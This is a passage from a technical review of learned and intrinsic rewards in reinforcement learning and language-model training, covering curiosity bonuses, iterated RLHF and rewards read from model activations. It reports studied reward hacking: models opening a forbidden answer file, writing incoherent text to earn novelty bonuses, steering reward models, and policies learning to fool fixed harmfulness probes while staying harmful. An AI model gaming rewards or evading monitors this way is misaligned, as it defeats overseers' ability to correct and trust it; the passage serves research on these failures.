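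In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He gives the first one a reward of −100, but it turns him into a believer who gives each later one +100. If each step is scored by the reward Bob gives it at the time, the first two steps cancel out and each further step adds 100, so converting him is the best policy for any planning horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. If influence is permanent and leads to a higher average reward than the AI could get without it, a long enough horizon always makes the influence worthwhile.

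A short horizon isn't a reliable solution because it favours clickbait, which gets a recommender clicks now but loses readers' trust later. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards some unwanted influence or risks making the AI so cautious that it does almost nothing. Periodically relearning the person's preferences might not help either, since someone the AI had drawn into conspiracy theories would by then ask for more of them.

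### Keeping a predictor ignorant

A curiosity bonus fits this pattern if the predictor's weights take the place of Bob's beliefs. For example, suppose an agent has two steps left. On the first, it can either read the manual for an unfamiliar machine or look at a wall. On the second, it will watch the machine start up. The manual is more novel than the wall, but reading it also teaches the predictor what the machine will do.

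| First step | Bonus on the first step | Bonus for the machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the manual | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Look at the wall | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

An agent that follows only the current bonus reads the manual. An agent whose training credits the first step with the later bonus compares $0.5 + 0.1\gamma$ with $0.2 + 1.0\gamma$, so it prefers the wall whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above one third. Choosing the wall doubles its total undiscounted bonus, because it avoids the one observation that would have taught its predictor how the machine works. This differs from the noisy-television problem because the machine is perfectly learnable.

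Prediction-error rewards create this incentive because the agent earns the full bonus for its error on the machine, no matter what it could have learned beforehand. Rewarding exact information gain wouldn't, because reading the manual can't reduce the total the agent expects to learn.

The claim that a curious agent could learn to do this is an inference. Krueger, Armstrong and Carroll and their colleagues didn't test curiosity rewards, and the behaviours that Burda and colleagues observed in their agents have simpler explanations. There are also good reasons to expect ordinary training to hide the incentive. If the agent updates its predictor only between batches of experience, reading the manual can't change the bonus for the machine within the same batch. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus 1,000 steps later has almost no weight, and a predictor may need much longer than that to change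 noticeably. The value function may also give the machine the same value whether or not the agent has read the manual, because the machine looks the same in both cases.

Some of the designs that help curious agents explore would weaken these protections. With non-episodic returns, an action can get credit for bonuses earned after the game ends. A policy that receives the visit counts or other statistics behind its bonus, as in the work of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, can distinguish a well-trained predictor from a poorly trained one. An outer loop that selected agents by their total curiosity reward would be even riskier, given the results with PBT. Agent57's controller chose between exploration policies by game score, so it didn't select for curiosity reward.

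The closest experiments use games in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and another, the follower, learns how to respond. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the follower worked out its response by querying the leader's policy. The leader learned to reward cooperation during the queries, which led the follower to cooperate, and then defected throughout the real game. In another game, the follower could quickly learn a response that gave the leader a medium reward, or slowly learn one that gave it a high reward. When the leader also received reward while the follower was learning, it no longer reliably found the better option. So a policy can learn to shape another model's training, and rewarding the policy during that training can change what it learns. Unlike this leader, which gained when its follower learned quickly, a curious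 agent would gain when its predictor learned slowly.

### Reward models retrained on a policy's own outputs

Language models provide more evidence, because many train in a similar loop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers, and the language model trains to get high scores from it. The reward isn't intrinsic, because it depends on people's judgments. But when developers retrain the reward model on the language model's new answers, those answers affect the language model's later rewards.

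A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited training data, if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. In the mathematics experiments in *Cooper* (2025), a policy's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its score from a fixed reward model rose to nearly the maximum. Training the reward model alongside the policy prevented this collapse but hardly raised peak accuracy, which reached 58.05%.

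*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a reward that learns to distinguish the policy's answers from human demonstrations. The policy found a shortcut based on answer length, and refitting the reward during training suppressed it. In comparisons with a standard instruction-tuned model, the policy reached 85.8% with refitting and 58.1% with a frozen reward.

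Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the most systematic test over several rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled the answers. The researchers then trained a new small reward model on those labels and a policy against that small model.

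The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, although the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimisation remained. Keeping the data from all earlier rounds worked best. If the policies had been steering their reward models towards easy rewards, we would expect the gap to have grown. However, the best results came from restarting the policy from the same base model each round, which would also erase any strategy it had learned for influencing the next reward model.

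When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous policy instead, it overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. They attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied after long training, though it could look like steering. A policy that gives nearly the same bad answer every time has little chance of finding a better one, even with an improved reward model.

Retraining a reward model may also miss some of its faults. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues had a language model read a policy's answers during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Without the penalties, these habits spread to most answers. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

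### Errors that reinforce themselves without steering

A training loop can strengthen its own errors even if the policy has no incentive to influence later rewards. The simplest case is a policy that gets a reward when its answer matches the most common answer among its own samples. Suppose it gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35% of the time, and various others in the remaining 25%. Each update follows only the current reward, but the wrong answer usually wins the vote, so training makes it more common, and it then wins more often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a policy converges on whichever answer was most likely at the start, right or wrong.

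Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, separate the two effects mathematically. They treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, which retrains on the policy's answers. The effective reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

The first term is the reward model's current score. In the second, $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters $\phi$ would change if this answer had slightly more weight in its training, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing $\phi$ would raise the policy's average score. The second term therefore measures steering, and standard RLHF leaves it out.

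Gauthier and colleagues find that standard training can still collapse. The policy exploits answers that the reward model scores too highly, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. In their small experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's true preferences. So an error that grows over several rounds isn't evidence that a policy has learned to steer its own training data.

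They propose restoring the steering term in an approximate form. They argue that a policy that anticipates retraining will avoid answers the reward model currently overrates. In a test with a language model of about a billion parameters, this method produced better-aligned answers than standard training. The argument depends on the reward model learning from accurate feedback. The same term also gives a bonus to any answer that pushes the reward model towards overrating that answer, so the argument is less reassuring when the policy can mislead the people who provide the feedback.

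For a curiosity reward, the steering term would have a harmful effect. Let $e_\phi(x)$ be the predictor's error on observation $x$, which serves as both its training loss and the agent's reward. One training step on $x$ with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the predictor's parameters by $-\alpha\nabla e_\phi(x)$, and the agent's average future reward changes by about

$$-\alpha\, \bar g \cdot \nabla e_\phi(x)$$

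where $\bar g$ is now the gradient of the average error over the observations the agent will visit. If training on $x$ also improves predictions about those observations, this quantity is negative. A curious agent that took steering into account would therefore avoid the observations that teach its predictor the most. This is also an inference, but it explains why foresight could help one kind of learned reward and harm another.

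### How to tell steering from accumulation

The evidence from reward models fits accumulation better than steering. This evidence is weak for agents with longer horizons, because standard RLHF mostly hides the incentive to steer. RLHF credits each answer for its current score, before the answer can affect the reward model.

A policy that steers its reward model's training would give up some reward now to get more later, as cooperating agents do in the unit test. Errors can accumulate without this sacrifice, because the policy follows the current reward at each step. Researchers could look for outputs that score worse than available alternatives but raise later scores once the reward model has trained on them. To test whether these outputs caused the increase, researchers could remove them from the training data, retrain the reward model and see whether the later scores fall.

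A more direct test would adapt context swapping by training two policies side by side and using each policy's outputs to train the other's reward model. Errors from limited capacity or a lack of variety should still build up, but a policy would no longer gain from shaping the reward model that its outputs train. If a behaviour that lowers immediate reward appeared in the ordinary loop and disappeared after the swap, steering of the reward model would explain it better than those errors.

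The same test would work for the agent with the manual. It should avoid the manual only if its own predictor trains on what it reads, the predictor updates before the machine starts, and the discount factor is high enough to make the wait worthwhile. If it still avoided the manual when the data trained another agent's predictor instead, there would have to be another cause, such as its own predictor already predicting the text so well that reading it earned little reward.

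## Curiosity bonuses in the training of language models

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program rewards it if the answer matches the known solution. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

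$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely.

This can narrow the model's methods quickly. Suppose a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in 30% of its attempts and with a symmetry argument in 1%. A group of eight attempts has a 94% chance of including a coordinate solution but only an 8% chance of including a symmetry solution. Training therefore usually reinforces coordinates, and symmetry becomes rarer. Researchers call the loss of randomness in the model's choices entropy collapse. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that a model's original solutions, right or wrong, became less likely during such training.

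Researchers often test for this loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Suppose model A always solves one of two problems and never the other, while model B solves each problem in 10% of attempts. Model A has the higher pass@1, 50% compared with 10%, but at $k = 64$ it is still at 50% while model B reaches 99.9%. *OrderGrad* (2026) describes experiments in which the original model overtook the trained one as $k$ grew. The interpretation is disputed, and *BODHI* (2026) cites researchers who attribute the pattern to overtraining rather than to less diverse reasoning.

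### Novelty when the environment is text

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe writing as a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the next state is the current state with that token added. Because the state and the action determine the next state exactly, a forward model like ICM's would make no errors on the raw text.

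All the randomness is in the policy, so novelty has to be measured from other signals, such as the probabilities the model gives its own words, its estimates of success, or its internal features. The survey suggests treating a pretrained language model as an implicit world model, since it has learned to predict text. On that view, the policy starts out as a copy of the world model, and a bonus for surprise rewards the policy for doing what it was unlikely to do.

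### The perplexity bonus

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count-based bonus in *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration). They turned each answer into a vector, sorted the vectors into bins with a random projection, and counted the answers in each bin. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring bins, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

They then used the model's surprise at its own answer. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens, the bonus is

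$$B_{\text{actor}}(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives each token. This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The total reward limits how much the bonus can add:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B_{\text{actor}}\right)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $\kappa$ is 3, $\alpha$ is 1, and the weight $\omega_t$ falls during training. The table shows the total when $\omega_t = 1$.

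| Typical token probability | Bonus | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 1.05 | −0.95 |
| 78% | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 5% | 0.33 (capped) | 1.33 | −0.67 |

The reward is highest for unfamiliar correct answers and lowest for confident wrong ones. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealised training step shifts the model's probabilities accordingly. An ordinary entropy bonus doesn't distinguish answers in this way, because it depends on the whole distribution over the next token, not on the token the model chose.

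### Earning the bonus with worthless text

A model can earn this bonus by writing odd text, much as a curious agent earns reward by watching a noisy television. The parallel isn't exact, because a particular odd phrase becomes less surprising as training makes it more likely. But the model can keep its text surprising by choosing words at random. If it picked each word from 30 equally likely ones, the uncapped bonus would stay at about 3.4, like the surprisal from the television with 30 channels.

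Averaging over tokens also favours odd wording over new ideas. If ten tokens with a probability of 10% each take a 3,000-token answer in a new direction, they add about 0.008 to the bonus. Slightly unusual wording throughout, which lowers the typical token probability from 95% to 90%, adds 0.054. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* makes a similar criticism of bonuses based on individual tokens, which a model can inflate by writing incoherently.

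The cap limits this incentive. Once the typical token probability falls below about 72%, stranger text doesn't increase the bonus, and no wrong answer can score as well as a correct one. The cap is much weaker when every answer in a group is wrong, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. For example, if four wrong answers score −0.95 and four others that are more surprising score −0.75, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in a group with four wrong and four correct answers and no bonus. The bonus alone then determines the update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this case by skipping groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, but Dai and colleagues used GRPO.

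Reducing the bonus's weight over time also helped. With a constant weight, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2, no better than without a bonus. Keeping the bonus strong early on and then removing it abruptly raised the average to 50.6, and more gradual schedules scored in between. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a plain entropy bonus. Small weights failed to prevent collapse, large ones produced incoherent noise, and no constant weight avoided both.

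### Disagreement among value heads

The second bonus in CDE uses PPO's value function, also called the critic. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, called heads, each of which estimates the final reward from the text so far. Each head can train on a different random share $\zeta$ of the data. As with disagreement among world models, the bonus is the spread of the estimates:

$$B_{\text{critic}} = \text{std}\big(\hat V_1(q, o_{\le t+1}), \dots, \hat V_K(q, o_{\le t+1})\big)$$

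Here $\hat V_j$ is the estimate from head $j$. If four heads estimate 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.22. The algorithm scales the bonus, caps it at a third of the size of the token's advantage, and adds it to that advantage.

Dai and colleagues prove a link between this bonus and visit counts. As the data and the number of heads grow, the spread approaches

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\zeta}{\zeta}}\;\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

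where $\phi$ is the feature vector of the situation, $\Lambda$ summarises the feature vectors in the data, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in the returns. If every situation had its own feature, the last factor would be about $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits.

The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known, fixed features, that the noise is independent, and that the data cover every direction in feature space. These are strong assumptions for a language model, whose features change as it trains. The constant is zero when $\zeta = 1$, because all the heads then fit the same data and agree. Yet the main experiments with two and four heads used $\zeta = 1$, so any disagreement between heads must have come from something the theorem leaves out, such as different starting weights. With four heads, lowering $\zeta$ to 0.5 changed the average score only from 48.5 to 48.4.

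Some looser evidence supports the link. The heads' disagreement fell steadily during training and was lower on training questions than on unfamiliar ones.

### Benchmark results and a rerun

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, for 300 steps. The table shows its accuracy on competition mathematics. The AIME column averages its scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, which count separately in the overall average.

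| Method | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.9 | 48.2 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.4 | 50.6 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
| PPO with 4 value heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 48.5 |
| PPO with 16 value heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.3 | 48.6 |

With the perplexity bonus, pass@16 on the 2024 AIME rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, which fits the aim of finding more varied solutions. But each AIME contest year has only 30 problems, so the 2.5-point gain in average accuracy amounts to less than one problem. Dai and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between repeated training runs.

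The perplexity bonus did worse when Li, Yang and colleagues reran it on three models for *DiPO* (2026). The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | CDE's perplexity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 42.7 | 41.5 |

Li and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own and may have tuned CDE less carefully. Still, most of the gain disappears in the first row, even though it uses the model from the original experiments.

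### Calibration collapse

Dai and colleagues also tracked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Early in GRPO training, correct answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones. The gap then shrank until it disappeared, which they call calibration collapse. With the perplexity bonus, the gap lasted throughout training, which they attribute to the larger penalty for confident mistakes. Calibration is useful because a user who samples several answers could use the model's confidence to choose among them.

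Li and colleagues' results suggest that the collapse isn't universal. After 300 steps of DAPO, wrong answers in their validation set still tended to have higher perplexity than correct ones. They also warn that the relationship may be missing early in training, whereas Dai and colleagues saw it early and found that it disappeared later. The two groups used different algorithms, and either the algorithm or the data could explain the difference.

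Broader evidence suggests that rewarding only correctness damages a model's probabilities. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) report that models rewarded only for correctness predicted the reference answers much worse than models trained to imitate those answers. Rewarding the log-probability of the reference answer largely avoided the problem, with similar or better accuracy. This reward favours low surprise at the known answer, so it doesn't conflict with rewarding surprise at the model's own reasoning.

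### Rewarding differences within a group

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, present DIVER, a method that compares a model's answers with one another using two measures. Textual diversity is an answer's average dissimilarity to the others in its group, based on shared word sequences. Equational diversity is the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer, so an answer with five formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.4.

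Adding such a score to the reward can change which policy is best. Hu and colleagues therefore use potential-based shaping, which rewards each step by the change in a quantity $d$, here the diversity of the text so far:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \gamma\, d(s_{t+1}) - d(s_t)$$

Hu and colleagues state a theorem that their shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For tasks that end, the usual guarantee requires the potential to be the same, normally zero, at every ending. The intermediate potentials cancel when the shaping rewards are summed, so answers that start and end at the same potential gain no advantage over each other. But in their method the final potential differs between answers, and the total is $\gamma^T d(o)$, the discounted diversity of the finished answer. This is the simple bonus they wanted to avoid. For example, with $\gamma = 1$ and a weight of 0.1, two correct answers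 with diversities of 0.2 and 0.8 earn 1.02 and 1.08, although the original reward was the same for both.

The safeguards against reward hacking matter more. Hu and colleagues capped the bonus, reduced its weight during training, and gave it only to correct answers. The last rule ensures that a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, even though the shaping theorem doesn't apply. When they gave the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers grew extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor.

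A model could still pad a correct answer with pointless formulas to make it look different. However, another language model, acting as judge, ranked DIVER's answers best for reasoning quality in 76.4% of cases, which is some evidence against widespread padding.

With both measures combined, DIVER averaged 43.1 on mathematics, compared with 40.7 for a version of GRPO that favours exploration and 41.8 for the best rival exploration method. On three tests outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8, compared with 55.2 and 56.0. Its pass@32 on the 2025 AIME was 6.7 points above the best rival's, a difference of two problems out of 30. In these experiments, the trained models also still outperformed the original model at $k = 1{,}024$, unlike in the results *OrderGrad* describes.

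### Keeping the bonus away from the final model

Restricting a curiosity bonus to correct answers doesn't protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied random network distillation to a language model's internal features. When they gave the bonus for all answers, the model could raise its reward with what they call "novel garbage", and training became unstable. Restricting the bonus to correct answers made the answers more varied, but mathematics scores fell slightly and performance on general-knowledge tests got worse.

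They solved this by training a separate explorer with the bonus. From its correct answers, they discarded any that exceeded a length limit or had repetition loops, then kept the shortest one for each problem. A second model, the student, imitated at most 500 of these answers per round and then trained on correctness alone. On three small base models, the student beat a model trained with DAPO, even when the DAPO run had four times as many steps. Separating the explorer from the student resembles Go-Explore's two phases.

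### Curiosity from in-context learning

The bonuses described so far reward unusual answers without checking whether the model learned anything from them. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* examines whether a model that learns from the sequence in its context, without weight updates, can measure learning well enough to reward it. The researchers trained a sequence model on random interactions with many related environments and froze it. They then trained a separate policy to collect informative observations, using rewards computed from the frozen model's predictions. The reward for a given sequence therefore stays the same throughout the policy's training.

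Their new reward asks how much an observation $s_t$ improves later predictions:

$$r_t = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\big[\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'}) - \log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'\setminus t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the sequence model's prediction, $h_{t'}$ is the history before step $t'$, and $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the same history with $s_t$ hidden.

The researchers prove that no reward computed from a finite number of these predictions equals the expected information gain in every environment. An observation can improve the next prediction just by showing the agent where it is. For example, an agent that already knows the whole house can still predict its next view better once it sees that it is in the kitchen.

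This problem disappears when each result depends only on the chosen action and fixed hidden facts, as in a series of separate experiments. The new reward then approaches information gain from below as the sequence gets longer. Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward also becomes computable, because the model can predict the result of repeating an action.

Both rewards were compared with surprisal on estimating an unknown function, guessing a secret colour code in the game Mastermind, and discovering how potions change stones in another game. Surprisal worked well in the noiseless versions of the two games. With noise, it did worse than random choices in all three tasks, while the other two rewards remained effective. The sequence models were trained for these tasks, unlike general language models, whose predictions are often poorly calibrated. A model trained on random interactions may also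 predict badly on the data a curious policy collects, and retraining it would make the reward non-stationary again.

### Small models and checkable answers

The language models in the CDE, DIVER and explorer-student experiments had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and all trained on mathematics. Larger models may start with a wider range of methods, so a bonus could help them less, or they may find subtler ways to earn the bonus. In June 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* found no study that compared the main intrinsic rewards for language models on a shared benchmark. Li and colleagues' rerun covers only one of these rewards.

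The most effective guard is also easy to apply in mathematics, because a program can check which unusual answers are correct. No program can check essays or advice this way, so a designer would have to rely on a learned judge, which the model might also learn to exploit.

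## Rewards read from a language model's own activations

When no program can check an answer, developers usually rely on a separate learned model to judge it, but they may be able to use less compute by judging it from a language model's own activations. As the model processes text, each layer computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. These vectors often contain information about abstract properties of the text, such as whether a claim is false or an answer is harmful. A function called a reader turns an activation into a score for one such property, and developers can use the score as a reward or a penalty in training.

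The simplest readers are linear. To build a difference-of-means reader for harmfulness, researchers average the activations on harmful answers and subtract the average on harmless ones. The result is a direction, and a new text's score is how far its activation lies along it. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), they differ only in the first number, so an activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5. A linear probe also scores text along a direction, but researchers train it to find the direction that best separates labelled examples.

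### Rewarding corrections

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, to correct its own false claims. Two probes find claims that are probably false. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one, and further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction resolves the problem. These estimates form the main part of the reward. The probes learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini itself.

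The complete system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from improvements to the rest of the answer when corrections were inserted while the model was still writing, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by roughly 31%, so the reward explains only part of the gain.

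### Where the activations come from

A reader needs a network to supply its activations. There are three main arrangements:

- A frozen copy of the original model processes the policy's text, and the reader uses the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues did this.
- The reader uses the current policy's activations, but the training algorithm treats each score as a constant (stopped gradients).
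- The reader uses the current policy's activations, and the training signal passes back through the score into the weights that produced them.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show what separates these arrangements. Let $c_t$ be the concept score after token $t$, and let $\rho$ turn the score into a cost. The gradient of the policy's expected cost $\omega$ has two terms:

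$$\nabla_\theta \omega = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho(c_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho'(c_t)\,\nabla_\theta c_t\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with text $\tau$. The first term changes which texts the policy is likely to write, and the second changes the score of a given text by changing the policy's activations on that text.

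Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer 60% of the time, at a cost of 2, and otherwise gives a harmless one that costs nothing. Training can halve the expected cost in either of these ways:

| | Chance of the harmful answer | Cost of the harmful answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Change through the first term | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Change through the second term | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |

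In the last row, the policy writes harmful answers as often as before. With a frozen copy, the second term is zero because the policy's weights don't affect the score of a given text. With stopped gradients, the training algorithm omits the second term, but the activations still change with the policy's weights, so the same text can get a different score later.

Freezing only the reader doesn't remove the second term. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) let gradients flow through probes whose weights stayed fixed, and the policies learned to get low scores while remaining harmful. Refitting the probes after every update sharply reduced harmful behaviour. One policy trained with refitted probes responded to a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it presented as a "bomb dish".

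### A forbidden file

Fel and colleagues tested all three arrangements on a reward-hacking problem. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and the target itself was in a file that the model was told not to open. The model could also succeed legitimately by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range. The task reward was 1 for a solution on the first attempt, 0.9 for one on the second and 0 for failure, whether or not the model had opened the file.

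The researchers subtracted a penalty based on the highest concept score in each run of the game. They compared this score with those of the other runs in a group of 32, and a run one standard deviation above the group's average normally lost 0.4. The penalty shrank when the task rewards in a group were similar and vanished when they were equal. This avoids a problem with CDE's perplexity bonus, which determined the update by itself when every answer in a group was wrong.

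With the task reward alone, the share of runs in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference. Removing the runs in which the model did this from the training data worked in only one of three attempts. With the concept penalty, all three arrangements nearly eliminated the behaviour within about ten updates, and honest solutions reached 96% to 98% by the end of training.

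The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. None of the models had trained on chess.

| Countdown training | Opened the chess file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward only | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty from the policy's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a separate frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

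The separate model was Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the policy, so its better result on chess may come from its size rather than from being frozen.

To measure how far the policies' representations had moved, Fel and colleagues ran the same texts through each policy and fitted a new probe to its activations. After 150 updates, the average cosine between the new and original probes' directions was 0.53 (equivalent to an angle of 58 degrees) when gradients had flowed through the score, and between 0.65 and 0.75 (49 to 41 degrees) for the other policies. Stopping the gradients therefore reduced the movement, but much of it remained. Letting gradients flow through the score also made the original probe much less reliable as a monitor.

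### Harmful answers

In a second experiment, the concept score was the whole reward. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose refusals had been disabled. A difference-of-means reader scored each token for harmfulness, and the algorithm penalized each token for the harm that followed it, giving less weight to later harm. Another penalty kept the policy close to the original model on ordinary instructions.

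The researchers compared the frozen-copy reward with continuously updated probes that let gradients flow through the score. For each method, they chose the least harmful version that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on general benchmarks and answered at least 80% of a set of safe prompts. On the harmful prompts used to choose these versions, the average harmfulness score fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 for both models with the frozen-copy reward, and to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama with the updated probes.

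The next table shows results on prompts that played no part in the choice. Lower harmfulness scores are better.

| Reader | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Safe prompts answered, Mistral | Safe prompts answered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 91% | 89% |
| Updated probe, gradients through the score | 0.21 | 0.30 | 91% | 86% |
| Current policy, gradients stopped | 0.01 | 0.02 | 72% | 73% |
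| Frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 67% | 81% |

The frozen copy reduced harm more at a similar level of general ability, but the resulting policies refused more safe requests. Mistral refused a third of the new safe requests. Reading the current policy with stopped gradients reduced harm about as much, so the result is better evidence for stopping gradients than for freezing the model. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the updated-probe method also used a different kind of reader and a different training algorithm.

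The type of reader affected the harmfulness scores. When the researchers used a frozen copy throughout and forced each answer to begin with a compliant phrase, the difference-of-means reader led to scores of 0.04 and 0.02, compared with 0.31 to 0.44 for other readers. The harmfulness experiments used only one training run per setting, so small differences mean little.

### How much ordinary training moves the features

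Representations also change when the reward does not depend on activations. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. They fitted a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation using a few features from a large dictionary. They used the same dictionary for the original model and all later versions, so each feature kept the same meaning.

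After 600 steps, 71.6% of the features active in either the original or the trained model were active in both. The largest change in any feature was about five times as great in a late layer as in an early one. The strengthened features mostly concerned operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical formatting, so this result is weak evidence of how much the model's representation of a concept such as harmfulness would change.

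Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the effect of drift on a reward. A small network took a language model's representations of a prompt and an answer and produced a bonus that Chu added to an ordinary reward. The network learned its task before the policy began training and then stayed fixed. If its output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in its input, drift can change the bonus by at most

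$$|\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_0)| \le L\,\lVert h_t - h_0\rVert$$

where $h_0$ and $h_t$ are the representations of the same text before training and at step $t$, and $\Phi$ is the bonus. A frozen encoder makes the right side zero.

| Encoder | Variance of the bonus over 1,000 steps | Win rate on an instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.002 | 90.8% |
| Changes with the policy | 0.087 | 87.1% |

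With both networks frozen, the same text should always get the same bonus, so the remaining variance of 0.002 must come from something else, such as changes in the texts. The comparison is only weak evidence for freezing, since it covers one model and one bonus. Even the changing encoder did better than the same training algorithm without any bonus, which had a win rate of 84.3%.

Other measurements of how stable concepts are seem to conflict. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a direction for distinguishing types of task had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the original direction after GRPO training. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), training with verifiable rewards largely preserved several concepts, while supervised fine-tuning compressed some of them. But the second study compared the distance between the average activations with and without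 a concept, which does not change if the direction only rotates.

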